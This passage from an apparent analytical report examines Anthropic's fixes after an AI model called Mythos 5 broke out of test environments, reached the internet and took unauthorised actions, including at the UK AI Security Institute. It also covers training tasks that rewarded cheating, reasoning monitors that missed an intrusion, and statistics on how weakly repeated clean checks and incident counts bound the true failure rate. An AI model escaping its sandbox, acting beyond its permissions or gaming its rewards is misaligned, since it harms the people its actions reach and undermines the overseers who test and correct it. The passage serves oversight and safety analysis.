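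### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic's main technical repair is a classifier, a program that checks whether a model is trying to break out of a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices. These include cutting off the internet by default, confirming this before every evaluation, and having the model try to escape beforehand under close supervision. Confirming the setup each time is better than fixing it once, but the testing organisations do this themselves, and Anthropic hasn't described any outside check on them.

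Anthropic tested its monitors against the known incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they too treated the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation as true.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which had been told that they had no internet access. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

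Closing the open connection would not prevent unauthorised actions in tests where the model is meant to have internet access. In a separate test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. That test seems to have started on 25 July, two days after Anthropic stopped its own.

According to the same account, Anthropic had checked its training tasks for more than a year for flaws that reward a model for cheating, but by spring 2026 its staff were creating tasks faster than the system could vet them. In April the company froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. This concerns training quality more than security, but it is the best-documented partial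 relapse at a developer other than OpenAI, and growth in the number of tasks was enough to cause it.

### Six clean checks

Suppose that outsiders test one of these fixes twice a year for three years, and it passes all six times. A failure rate as high as 39% per check still can't be excluded at 95% confidence. If *p* is the chance that the fix has failed by any one check, and the checks are independent, then the chance of six passes is (1 − *p*)⁶. This falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%.

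The true rate may be far lower than 39%, which is only the highest rate that still fits the results. Twelve clean checks would lower that limit to about 22%. Getting it below 5%, the quarterly risk assumed in the earlier example of 20 controls, would take 59 clean checks in a row, or almost 15 years of quarterly testing.

A company can gather results faster by testing many controls at once. Testing 20 controls in each of three quarters gives 60 results. But if one budget cut could disable all 20 controls together, those 60 results may provide little more evidence than three would.

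The calculation also assumes that a check never misses a failure. If testers notice only half of the failures, six clean checks are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 79%. Testers are likely to miss some failures when these are rare events in huge records. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs involved an intrusion. Before July, the company generally reviewed only a sample of such records. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had about a 36% chance of including at least one of the six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it.

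Anthropic's search of 481 million records is much better evidence, partly because it found all four known incidents again. But a search that detects only 47% of intrusions would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The four incidents were also alike, and the people who designed the search already knew about them, so the search may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

### Companies that look harder report more

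The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how many happened, how many it found and how many it chose to publish. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, finds eight and publishes all eight, while another has 40, finds four and publishes two. The second developer would report a quarter as many incidents as the first despite having four times as many.

Anthropic's count, like OpenAI's, rose because the company searched its old records, not because its security was getting worse. Without that search, its record for these tests might still show no incidents, since the victims it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. A developer that has never searched its records can truthfully say it knows of no incidents.

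Outsiders learn of some failures whether or not the company looks for them. Grok's posts were public, so xAI could hardly have hidden them, and anyone who downloaded Claude Code could find the source map. But outsiders may see no sign of stolen model weights or a contractor's excessive access. xAI's poor record on Grok's prompts is therefore fairly solid evidence about how it controlled those prompts, but weak evidence about whether it protects its weights worse than a rival with fewer publicly known failures.

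Publishing incidents makes a company look less safe when readers compare companies by the number of headlines. When METR disclosed its two security incidents, it added that a first scan of its evaluations had found no sign of agents hacking anyone else. Another evaluator could have said nothing and looked just as safe. METR's scan may be right, but Anthropic's first search missed an intrusion.

Incident counts would be easier to compare if each company published how many records it searched, over what period and by what method. A company could also plant records of fake intrusions without telling the people running the search, then publish the share they found. If they found 18 out of 20, a report of no real incidents would be much stronger evidence that the records contained none.
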